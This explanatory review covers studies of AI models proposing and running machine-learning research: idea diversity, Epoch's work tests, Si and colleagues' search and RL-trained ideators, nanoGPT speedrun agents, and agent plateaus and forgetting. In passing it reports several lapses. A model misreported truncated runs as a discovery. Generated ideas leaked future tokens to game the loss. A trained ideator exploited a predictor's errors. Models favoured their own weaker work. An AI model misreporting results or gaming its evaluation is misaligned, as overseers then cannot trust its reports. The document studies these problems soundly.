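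GPT-5.4-mini summarized the human ideas and those from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one sentence each. The main verb was "integrate" for 34% of the AI ideas and 2% of the human ones, and "replace" for 1% of the AI ideas and 9% of the human ones. People more often found one part of a method that didn't work well and replaced it.

The two models' ideas were also more similar to each other than to the human idea based on the same papers. If that is true of other models, using several of them to generate ideas would add less variety than one might hope.

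Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved further from the human pattern when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, and also when they reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning turned on, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose motivations that differed from the human pattern, about as much as Gemini's did, even though GPT-5.4-mini rated its proposals slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones. A reviewer who read its proposals one at a time would have found little to criticize.

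The human and model ideas were produced and selected differently, though, which weakens the comparison. The models got a handful of papers and a request to find gaps across them, which invites an answer that connects the papers. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference when they tried other wordings, but the human authors never had this task. Their reading lists were compiled afterwards from the finished papers. The human ideas had also already survived experiments and peer review. If researchers have many ideas for combining two methods but most of them fail, few would be published, and the difference between people and models could be smaller at the proposal stage than it is in these numbers.

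The study also didn't test any of the ideas, so it can't show that combining things is a bad strategy. Patel's argument for fast progress depends partly on models being good at connecting nearby fields. But any strong habit is a risk in a long search, because ideas that don't fit it will rarely come up.

A newer study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), measured how closely the ideas of many AI agents matched those of human research communities and found a similar gap. On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level at matching ideas and 26% at matching cited papers. Neither more background material nor more recent training made much difference. Models that might have seen the relevant papers from 2026 matched fewer human ideas than models trained before then. The model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, also got the lowest quality ratings. Matching human ideas is evidently different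 from having good ones, so neither of these studies directly measures usefulness.

### Models at work in a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried a more practical test by giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports the round published in November 2026, found that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The one partial exception was a data centre analysis, which two Claude models did as well as a contractor would.

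These percentages are the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, and easy items count as much as hard ones (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Work that scored 65% would still have to be redone or corrected. The average also covers tasks such as graphic design, so it isn't a measure of research ideas.

On the research tasks, which are more relevant here, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

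An earlier round, in October, consisted of 11 tasks for six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about what those models could do. Hong and colleagues found that the models being tested could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The Stanford reviewers had found much the same weakness in the proposals of 2024.

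The models are improving quickly at some of this work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the best average in October, 65%, so the top score rose by 17 points in about a month if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. But the models' preference for their own work is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace expert raters with AI ones, because it would add a systematic error to ratings that are already noisy. In the 2024 study, the best AI rater agreed with the experts' ranking only 53% of the time, less often than the experts agreed with each other.

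Epoch has also scored ideas by their results rather than by opinion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test is hard because Epoch chose a target already known to work, and most human researchers would probably also fall short if they had to match one particular success.

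### When a rating is worth having

Even inaccurate ratings can be useful if they take little enough effort. Suppose that ratings and real payoffs both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$. The top-rated of $n$ ideas then has an expected payoff of $r$ times the expected payoff of the best of $n$, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The expected best of 100 ideas is 2.5, so with a correlation of 0.2, the top-rated one would have an expected payoff of only 0.5. Testing two random ideas and keeping the better one would give an expected payoff of 0.56. With a correlation of 0.5, rating 100 ideas and choosing the top-rated one would be worth about as much as testing six random ideas and keeping the best. If the correlation is negative, as it was for the excitement ratings of Claude's ideas, choosing the top-rated idea is worse than choosing at random.

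Rating ideas before testing them is more worthwhile when the tests are slow or expensive. The Stanford reviewers took about half an hour per proposal, so rating 100 would take one person about 53 hours, half as long as carrying out one project. Given those times, using ratings with a correlation of 0.2 is about as good as testing ideas at random. Even a weak rating would be well worth having before a full-size training run that costs millions of dollars. But some changes to small models take only 25 minutes to test, which is less time than an expert needs to read the proposal properly. For those changes, it makes more sense to skip the expert ratings and have a program run the experiments.

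Experts are more useful for finding faults than for predicting success. They can often tell that a proposal is too vague to carry out, needs hardware that nobody has or repeats a recent paper, and rejecting such proposals saves a lot of work. A high novelty score mainly means that the idea is unfamiliar to a few experts. In the Stanford studies it didn't mean that the idea worked, and the AI ideas seemed less novel once there was code to look at. Rating ideas one at a time also can't show that an ideator has only 200 of them.

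## Letting models learn from experiments on their own ideas

In the second Stanford study, researchers took about 100 hours to carry out each proposal, so a model could have learned from only a few results. If a program does the coding and testing, a model can see how hundreds of its ideas turned out before it writes the next ones. Si and colleagues built such a program and reported the results in January 2026. To have the model learn from the experiments, they tried putting the results in its prompt and, separately, retraining it on them.

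### Turning a proposal into a score

Their executor has three parts. The implementer gives the proposal and the starting code to a language model, which writes ten versions of the necessary edit. If an edit doesn't fit the code, the implementer returns the error to the model, which can try up to two more times. The implementer keeps the first edit that fits. A scheduler then finds free graphics processors, and a worker runs the experiment and records the score. None of these steps checks that the edit does what the proposal describes.

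The pre-training task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight processors. Si and colleagues gave every idea 25 minutes of training and compared the losses, because the ideas would have taken very different amounts of time to reach the target. They measured the time to reach the target only for the best recipe.

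The post-training task was to improve GRPO, a widely used method for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. It also reweights answers as the model changes and limits the effect of any single answer. The score was the highest accuracy on the test problems at any point during training, which slightly favours lucky runs.

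In early versions of the pre-training task, some ideas leaked upcoming words by changing attention. During training, a language model predicts all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage at once, and a mask hides the later tokens from each prediction. These ideas let information past the mask, so the model had partial access to the token it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues changed the final test so that the model predicted one token at a time, which left no later tokens to leak. They also fixed the test settings and, for the maths task, moved the scoring code to a file that the executor couldn't open. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko's code for much the same reason.

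### Ten rounds of search

The search begins with a batch of new ideas, 50 for maths or 80 for pre-training. The ideator writes each later batch in two parts. For one part, it is given earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths. For the other, it is given a random sample of all the ideas tried so far and has to propose completely different ones. The two parts start out equal in size, and the share of variants gradually grows. AlphaEvolve works similarly, but its models edit code directly instead of first proposing ideas in English.

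Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each ran ten batches on both tasks and coded their own ideas.

| | Maths accuracy | Time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best recipe from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best recipe by people | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The feedback helped. Si and colleagues compared the first three batches of GPT-5's pre-training search with 240 ideas that GPT-5 wrote without seeing any results. The two did about equally well in the first batch, before the search had any feedback, and the search was clearly ahead from the second batch on.

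GPT-5 and Sonnet soon stopped improving, though. Sonnet found its 69.4% recipe in the third batch and spent the rest of the search on variations of the same approach. Opus kept improving on both tasks, and its best pre-training recipe came from the last batch. But it reached only 61.6% on maths, well below Sonnet's 69.4%. Ten batches are too few to tell whether Opus was about to level off too.

A language model sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code.

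| Task and model | Ideas that only changed settings | Best result from settings | Best result from new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, GPT-5 | 5% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Maths accuracy, Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Maths accuracy, Opus 4.5 | 4% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training loss, GPT-5 | 15% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training loss, Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training loss, Opus 4.5 | 9% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

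So the models did much more than adjust settings, and new code usually led to the best result. The exception was the most successful recipe, Sonnet's simpler version of GRPO, which left out the reweighting and the limits. People had already written that method into the starting code as an option, though Sonnet deserves credit for trying it and tuning it well.

Opus's best pre-training recipe combined about a dozen familiar techniques, such as wider layers, extra connections that skip over layers, a higher learning rate, and averaging the parameters over the course of training. The starting code had a loss of 3.255. The best single change that Si and colleagues list lowered it only to 3.239, while the whole combination lowered it to 3.141. Most of the gain seems to have come from combining and tuning many small improvements.

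The search probably also missed some good ideas. Si and colleagues noticed that several proposals resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models hadn't looked up. One proposal, to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same problem, scored 19.2%, far below the starting code. Another was to mix information from the last few tokens into the current one before each attention layer, but the executor never got it to run. Published methods don't always work in a new setting, but these two may have failed more because of the executor than because of the ideas.

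### What the speedrun record represents

The search beat the human result on one task and fell far short of it on the other, largely because the two human results took very different amounts of work. On the task the search won, the human result of 68.8% was the best entry by a student in a Stanford course on language models, where the same task was an assignment with the same limit on training time. The search beat that entry by only 0.6 points, and it had 500 attempts per model.

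The human record of 2.1 minutes came from more than a year of cooperation, in which each new record built on the code of earlier ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest back to a program from early 2024 that took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the speedrunners had cut this to three minutes. The record stayed there until July, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds over the next three months. The search by Si and colleagues started from code that took 35.9 minutes, close to where people had begun, and got about a fifth of the way to the human record on a logarithmic scale.

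The search also couldn't use some of the speedrunners' methods, because the executor often failed on complicated changes and couldn't install new packages. The speedrunners saved a lot of time by making the same calculations run faster, for example with custom code for the graphics processors and a newer attention library. The gap between 19.7 and 2.1 minutes therefore partly reflects the executor's limits and the short search, not just the quality of the ideas. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis by one of the researchers, argues that AI can search more versions of a learning algorithm than people can explore by hand. That is plausible, but the speedrunners got much further than the AI search by building on one another's work.

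Their progress also shows that a run of small gains doesn't necessarily mean good ideas are running out. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists about 30 steps that took the record from 214 to 132 seconds, most of which saved less than 3%. But on 28 October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words. This sixfold speedup was larger than all the earlier ones since the start of 2025 combined. The hints may help large models much less, since those models have time to learn common word sequences themselves.

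### Agents enter the contest

By May 2026, AI agents had briefly beaten the human record on a narrower version of the speedrun. Entrants may change only the optimizer, its settings and the model's initial parameters, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

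The agents were good at tuning and combining methods, but they depended on people to publish new ones. Claude's record used a variant of the optimizer Muon that a human entrant had posted during the contest. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Some of the new ideas may have deserved a better test, because the agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first adjusting its learning rate, which Wen and colleagues had found can be misleading.

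Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same contest. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days. The second result closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. These percentages imply that the human record had fallen to about 2,600 steps by then, so people had also improved considerably on the 2,990 steps reached in May.

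### Why the average idea improved but the best one didn't

In their other experiment, Si and colleagues used the results to retrain the ideator, a smaller open model called Qwen3-30B, with GRPO itself. The model wrote a batch of ideas, the executor tested them, and GRPO raised the probability of ideas that scored above the batch's average. Ideas that failed to run scored zero. A pre-training batch had 128 ideas and used up to 1,024 graphics processors at once.

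The average score improved on both tasks. For maths, it rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. But the best score in each batch went up and down with no clear trend.

Training can raise the average score of a model's ideas without improving the best one. Suppose a model writes ten ideas. Five don't run and score 0, four match the starting code at 48, and one scores 60, so the average is 25.2. After training, only three fail to run, six score 48, and one still scores 60. The average is now 34.8, almost exactly the increase that Si and colleagues saw.

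Their pre-training figures are consistent with this explanation. The reward was one divided by the loss, so a working idea that only matched the starting code would get about 0.307. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the share of working ideas rose from 63% to 80%. The larger share alone could explain the higher average, even if every working idea had only matched the starting code.

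The ideas also became much more alike. At the start, 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas in a batch were one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalization layer for another or averaging the parameters over recent versions of the model. After 68 rounds, 119 were, which left only nine other ideas per batch, down from 77. If 2% of those other ideas were outstanding, the chance of finding at least one in a batch would drop from 79% to 17%.

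The model's reasoning before proposing an idea also got much shorter, whereas training on maths problems often makes reasoning longer. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so the training favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

This result is expected from a method that maximizes the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 48, while an ambitious one has a 10% chance of scoring 70 and otherwise scores 0. The ambitious idea averages 7, so training discourages it. But anyone who can test 100 ideas and keep the best should prefer ambitious ones, because at least one will almost certainly score 70.

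Common ideas also have an advantage because they are common. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) attributes this to a feedback loop. If two ideas are equally good but the model proposes one ten times as often, training reinforces that one ten times as often, and the gap in how often the model proposes them grows.

*REI* (2026) reports a similar collapse in ideas for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. Changing the loss formula often helps immediately, so training strongly reinforces such ideas. Representing each user's several interests may help less at first but lead to larger gains after more work. A model that learns from immediate results tends to abandon that direction too early.

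Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the maths task. They showed the model ideas from the previous round, rewarded it for writing more, and penalized ideas that resembled earlier ones. The reward for length kept the reasoning long but didn't improve the scores. With the penalty, the ideas stayed as varied as before, but the scores rose no faster than in the original run. The team stopped all three runs early, so the results are weak evidence that such remedies can't work.

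### Training on predicted results

Another obstacle is cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that testing 25,600 ideas on a model with 486 million parameters would cost over $16 million. In October 2026, they instead tried training an ideator mostly on a second language model's predictions of how much each idea would help.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, suggests that these predictions can be fairly good. It covers 2,653 results from nine experimental set-ups. A language model's rankings of new experiments had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real rankings, which rose to 0.77 when the model could read earlier results from the same set-up. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for expert ratings, picking the top-rated of 100 ideas would then be worth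 about as much as testing 24 random ones and keeping the best, compared with six without the earlier results. Access to earlier results mattered more than the choice of model, since the weakest of 13 models predicted better with them than the strongest did without them.

These predictions cover known kinds of changes to small models, so they aren't directly comparable with the Stanford experts' ratings of free-form proposals. But they also helped in an actual search, in which the predictor chose which 24 experiments to run. The best improvement found was 16% larger when the predictor had earlier results from the start.

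Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to propose changes to training recipes. GPT-6 Sol predicted the result of each proposal using records of 100 real experiments. Proposals that repeated earlier ones ranked below all other workable ones, and a proposal got a bonus if few others in its group took the same approach. The team paused the training three times to test some of the proposals with the highest predicted results, and added the real results to the predictor's records. In total, the team used 200 real experiments.

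They then tested the ideator with real experiments on models whose sizes or training lengths it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the results for ordinary next-token models. The gains are reductions in prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Ideator | Average gain of four ideas | Best gain of four ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 11.4 |
| The same, with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 |
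| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 23.4 |

This time the best idea improved along with the average. The results were similar for diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Running the 200 real experiments, predicting the other results and training the ideator cost about $56,000, compared with about $60,000 for the 300 experiments used for the prompts in the table.

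But improving the best of four ideas is much easier than improving the best of hundreds. Before training, the best of the four was 19 points above the average, and afterwards it was six points above. If the gains followed a bell curve, the untrained model's best idea would overtake the trained model's once each had tested about 26 ideas. This rough calculation probably overestimates the untrained model, since much of its spread came from very bad ideas. Still, training may have made the model better for a short search and worse for a long one, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. Their best-of-four result for next-token models also rose little after the second round of real tests.

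The real tests were essential because, in a version without them, the ideator learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. By the end, the predictor picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, it wrongly predicted that a harmful change to the amount of text processed between parameter updates would improve NanoChat, one of the model families. The share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30% to 79%. In the main version, the first round of real tests included seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The share later fell to 8%.

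Even accurate predictions can make proposals more alike. On OLMo-3, another model family, the share of proposals that used a Muon-type optimizer rose from 7% to 78%. This was sensible, since 93% of those proposals improved the model in real tests, but the ideator had learned to recommend a method that people had already invented. The researchers had also written the library of settings that the ideator could change, although it could combine them freely and suggest new variants of some.

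Training on predicted results therefore solves much of the cost problem, but there is little evidence yet that it leads to new kinds of ideas. The gains were also very uneven, with the largest on the Qwen3 family. Without that family, the trained model's average gain was only 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, which already used Muon, no ideator improved the recipe by much more than the random variation between runs, and the trained model's ideas made it slightly worse on average.

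## Why long runs of research agents stop improving

Unlike the ideators that Si, Lin and their colleagues trained, a research agent also runs its own experiments and can look back at everything it has tried. This memory should help it avoid repeating mistakes, but experiments from October 2026 suggest that it also makes agents more cautious, and that many start improving again when they lose the memory.

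### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released a very simple research agent called autoresearch. It may change anything in a script that trains a small language model, including the network design, the optimizer and the settings, but not the separate file that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions.

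The agent edits the script, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its prediction error on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the error fell and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It does this about 12 times an hour until someone stops it. The time limit makes the experiments comparable, but it also favours changes that reduce the error within five minutes.

Fortune (2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. So the changes worked beyond the small model the agent had found them on, and they improved code that an expert had written.

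Most of the changes were small. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart of a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 edits. The kept edits included smaller batches, a longer slowdown at the end of training, higher learning rates for some parameters and shorter attention windows. In that run 18% of the edits helped, compared with about 3% in the run of 700. The two counts may use different standards for what helped, so the lower rate may not mean that the agent was running out of ideas.

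Other researchers have since given similar agents more time and money, and the best score usually stopped rising well before the budget ran out. There are three plausible explanations. The model may have used up its relevant knowledge, so its remaining ideas are poor. The search may be badly managed, so the agent doesn't try its good ideas or tests them badly. Or there may be little room left to improve on the task. A stronger model would help in the first case, and better software around the same model would help in the second. Neither would help much in the third.

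### Longer sessions, smaller edits

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to scale up a search: running one agent for longer, running four agents separately, and running four agents that could see each other's programs and scores. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The four tasks were Karpathy's training script, a programming contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, a puzzle about reaching squares on a grid in as few moves as possible, and an exercise published by Anthropic to write fast code for a simulated processor. Each run had a budget of $20, or $40 for the processor code.

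All three approaches plateaued. In the second half of the budget, the four separate agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% on the rectangles and 2.4% on the processor code, though they kept improving on the grid puzzle. On Karpathy's script, four agents did no better than one.

The agents' behaviour also changed as their sessions got longer. A session is the record of an agent's messages, reasoning and results, which the model works from at each step. On the rectangle problem, agents began with edits of about 100 lines. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars, it was changing only a few lines at a time and reasoning at most a third as much before each edit.

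On the processor code, agents working alone often stopped trying. In 532 of 763 turns they produced no new program, and in all but one of those turns they announced that they had reached a plateau. These turns used two thirds of the money. One agent wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration", when its code took 1,710 cycles. It later got the code down to 1,644 cycles, and a team of agents got down to 1,077.

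Another agent had a promising idea but never tested it. It first rejected the idea because of a mistaken estimate. It later noticed the mistake and worked out most of the details, but still decided that the change was too complicated and risky. It went eleven turns in a row without producing a new program. The agent hadn't run out of ideas, although nobody knows whether the untested one would have worked.

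Tan and colleagues' remedy is to periodically delete every agent's session and all the earlier programs except the best one. New agents then start from that program with the original instructions. The table compares average results over three runs for the same total cost. The agents in the last column also shared their programs, and they were reset three times.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four sharing agents that forget |
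|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, score in thousands (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor code, cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Karpathy's script, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

A second experiment separates the effect of forgetting from that of sharing, which the previous comparison didn't. Tan and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving on the rectangles and let each make 30 more proposals, either with its old session and files or with only the best program.

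| Agents at a plateau | Gain if they continued | Gain if they forgot |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents sharing programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Forgetting also cost roughly half to two thirds as much, because the model had less to read. Over the first ten proposals, the typical edit was 40 lines for agents that forgot and six for those that continued. The result comes from only one task and three repeats, and the gains after forgetting varied a lot, especially for the sharing agents.

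One run on the processor code suggests why sharing and forgetting work well together. A team of agents had reduced the code to 1,201 cycles, a few cycles at a time. After the team forgot, one agent tried a completely different way of reading the data. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the old code. The agent then borrowed a trick from another agent's program and reached 1,136. An agent working alone might well have given up after the second attempt.

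Forgetting helps less each time, though. On the rectangles, the average best score rose by 11.2% after the first time, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. The new sessions also narrowed in the same way as the old ones.

### Eight runs, five kinds of solution

If an agent's early choices limit what it tries later, separate runs of the same agent should get stuck in different places. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found this in eight runs of one agent on what was probably the same grid puzzle. Each run went long stretches without improving, and the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.

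To see whether the runs had also tried different things, Cai and colleagues asked a language model to describe each program in a standard format and then judge which of two programs was more like a third. They used many such judgements to draw a map that places similar programs close together. Each run's programs mostly stayed in one region, and the eight runs together occupied five regions. The number of regions depends partly on the grouping method, but the map itself seems reasonable. On five tasks, such maps agreed with an average of 85% of the judgements the team had set aside for checking.

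The remedy, fork-and-flush, combines two changes. Forking means copying the agent's files to four new agents, letting each work for a while, and continuing with the best one. Flushing means clearing the chat history, so the new agents have the files but not the reasoning behind them. A run starts with four agents working from nothing, then forks and flushes after a third and two thirds of the budget. Each of the twelve trials gets about 6% of the budget, so together they use about 70%.

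Cai and colleagues tested fork-and-flush on 13 tasks, with some runs lasting several days. They scored results from 0 for the worst on each task to 1 for the best. At the same total cost, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54, and a single long run averaged 0.47. On the 11 less expensive tasks, they also tested forking and flushing separately. A single run scored 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57, and both together 0.71. Clearing the history therefore helps even when an agent keeps all its files.

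A fresh start doesn't reliably lead to a new kind of solution. On a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents hardly moved on the map. The fourth moved about ten times as far as any single run moved in one step after its early stages, and its run finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for a typical single run. Forking presumably helps because it gives the search several chances at such a jump.

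Results also differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On the rectangle problem, fork-and-flush more than doubled the average score, from 23.7 to 57.5. On a layout problem, all three methods averaged between 72.6 and 72.8, but the scale makes such tiny differences look much larger. On a task about arranging database queries, the best run of every method scored exactly 27.05. That may be the best possible score, or the model may have been unable to find a better solution.

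The spread in scores between runs therefore helps show why they stop improving. Cai and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. When a puzzle was very easy or far too hard for a model, its runs ended with similar scores. Scores differed most when the model performed about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. On the grid puzzle, a run stuck at 68.3 can't have reached the limit of the task or of the model's knowledge, because another run of the same model scored 100. When all the runs stop at the same score, the limit could still be the task or the model's knowledge.

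### Standard tricks, idle processors and frozen logs

Agents also waste time in simpler ways. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) asked four agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, covering subjects such as power grids, chemical mixtures and images of Mars. Each agent had eight GPUs and 12 hours. On each benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result on a held-out test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 4.4%.

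Nearly all of the gains came from standard techniques, which the agents often mistook for new ideas. Claude repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, which researchers have used for years, as a creative breakthrough. Processors were often idle because agents ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them in parallel. The searches also narrowed. An agent might find a helpful change in the first hour, then spend much of the remaining time adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it. Codex typically wrote one long script within the first hour, then let it run more than a hundred experiments without looking at the results.

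Zhong and colleagues wrote short documents to correct these habits. In one, they told the agent to search the literature and play a "crazy research scientist" who despises small adjustments. In another, they explained how to keep the processors busy. They also used a checklist to have the agent consider every hour whether it was doing anything a domain expert would find interesting. Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

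On the power grid benchmark, Opus had already reduced the error by 64% with standard techniques. With the new instructions, it noticed that the error measures how far a prediction violates the laws of physics, so it could train a model to reduce that violation directly, without correct answers. It then used the model's predictions as a starting point for solving the physical equations and reduced the error by 91%.

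The same model produced both results, which is good evidence that the first search was badly managed. It isn't conclusive, because the literature search may have given the agent new knowledge. Bolder instructions improved Codex's results on 12 benchmarks but made them worse on eight.

Older agents often failed before the quality of their ideas mattered much. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five research papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the tests and the code for earlier methods. An agent based on GPT-5 then had 12 hours to beat the earlier methods. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and on average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Most runs ended with something worse than the methods the agent had been given.

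The one success, on explaining predictions about data that changes over time, beat the paper's own method on one of two main measures. Progress generally levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve. The agents mostly spent the extra time on retries.

Some of the failures had little to do with ideas. One agent, using Claude Code, started a training job that crashed. The job's log stopped updating at 12:57 pm, and the agent checked it at least six times over the next eight hours. It noticed that the time of the last update hadn't changed, but decided that the output was probably delayed.

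Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether better ideas would help by telling the agent the main idea of the missing method. The agent still didn't beat the earlier methods, and on one task its version of the idea never produced any data. They conclude that execution was a bigger problem than ideas, though their figures are a little less clear. Scores averaged 53% of the papers' results with the hint and 39% without it, and on one task the hinted score was far higher than in any run without the hint. Each task had only one hinted run, so some of the difference could be luck, but the hint may have helped.

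Tools that make execution easier help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. With these, GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark about improving small language models rose from 23.2 to 26.9. That is still far below the 51.1 scored by the versions that the small models' own developers trained.

### New goals bring out new ideas

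A model may know many useful ideas that it never proposes because the task doesn't call for them. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Karpathy's set-up with nine goals, such as the smallest model, the least memory or the fastest text generation. For every goal, the trained model's prediction error had to stay below a fixed limit. Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra ran each search, with up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each.

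The searches produced 32 distinct findings, which Chen and colleagues sorted into nine families. By their count, Karpathy's original search had found only two changes to the network design, apart from routine tuning. In one of the new searches, where the goal was a smaller model, agents replaced eight separate layers with one layer that the model applies eight times, and let the model learn how much weight to give each pass. The best program for this goal needed 13.2 million parameters instead of 50.3 million. When the gowas to reduce memory use, the best program needed 0.37 gigabytes instead of 44.

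Many of the findings resemble published research, so the agents may have been partly recalling known ideas. The gains were probably so large partly because nobody had tuned the starting program for these goals. Still, the results suggest that a search with a single goal uses only a small part of what a model knows.

Ideas from one search could also help another. After an agent had made the model smaller, a second search cut the computation needed for training by a third without making the model larger. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave an agent the collected findings and asked for the best possible predictions after an hour of training. The resulting program reduced the training loss from 2.675 to 2.544 with the same amount of data. They compared it with the original program, not with one produced by a search without the findings, so it isn't clear how much the findings contributed.

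Some gains disappeared when training lasted longer. Chen and colleagues trained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. Several were ahead of the original program for 40 to 50 minutes, but all six finished behind it. In at least two cases, the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the halfway point, so the ideas themselves may still have been good.

More elaborate software didn't reliably produce better searches. A simple method that keeps one program and tries one change at a time came second of seven methods with Opus 5 and second of six with GPT-6. It beat several systems that coordinated teams of agents or kept branching lists of hypotheses. With only 100 experiments, these searches may have been too short for the simple method's disadvantages to appear.

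### When execution is easy

Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue in *Athanor* (2026) that, as agents get better, the bottleneck moves from having plausible ideas to carrying them out and checking them. They built a system that runs training jobs, stores models and scores results so that agents can concentrate on research. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight graphics processors, then had 104 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pre-trained.

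The agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tasks that the agents didn't know about, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The developer's own general-use version scored 66.5 and 47.9. The project cost about $12,000, mostly for the processors, which had jobs running 93% of the time. These results are strong evidence that good tools let current agents do useful research, although Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same agents without the system for comparison.

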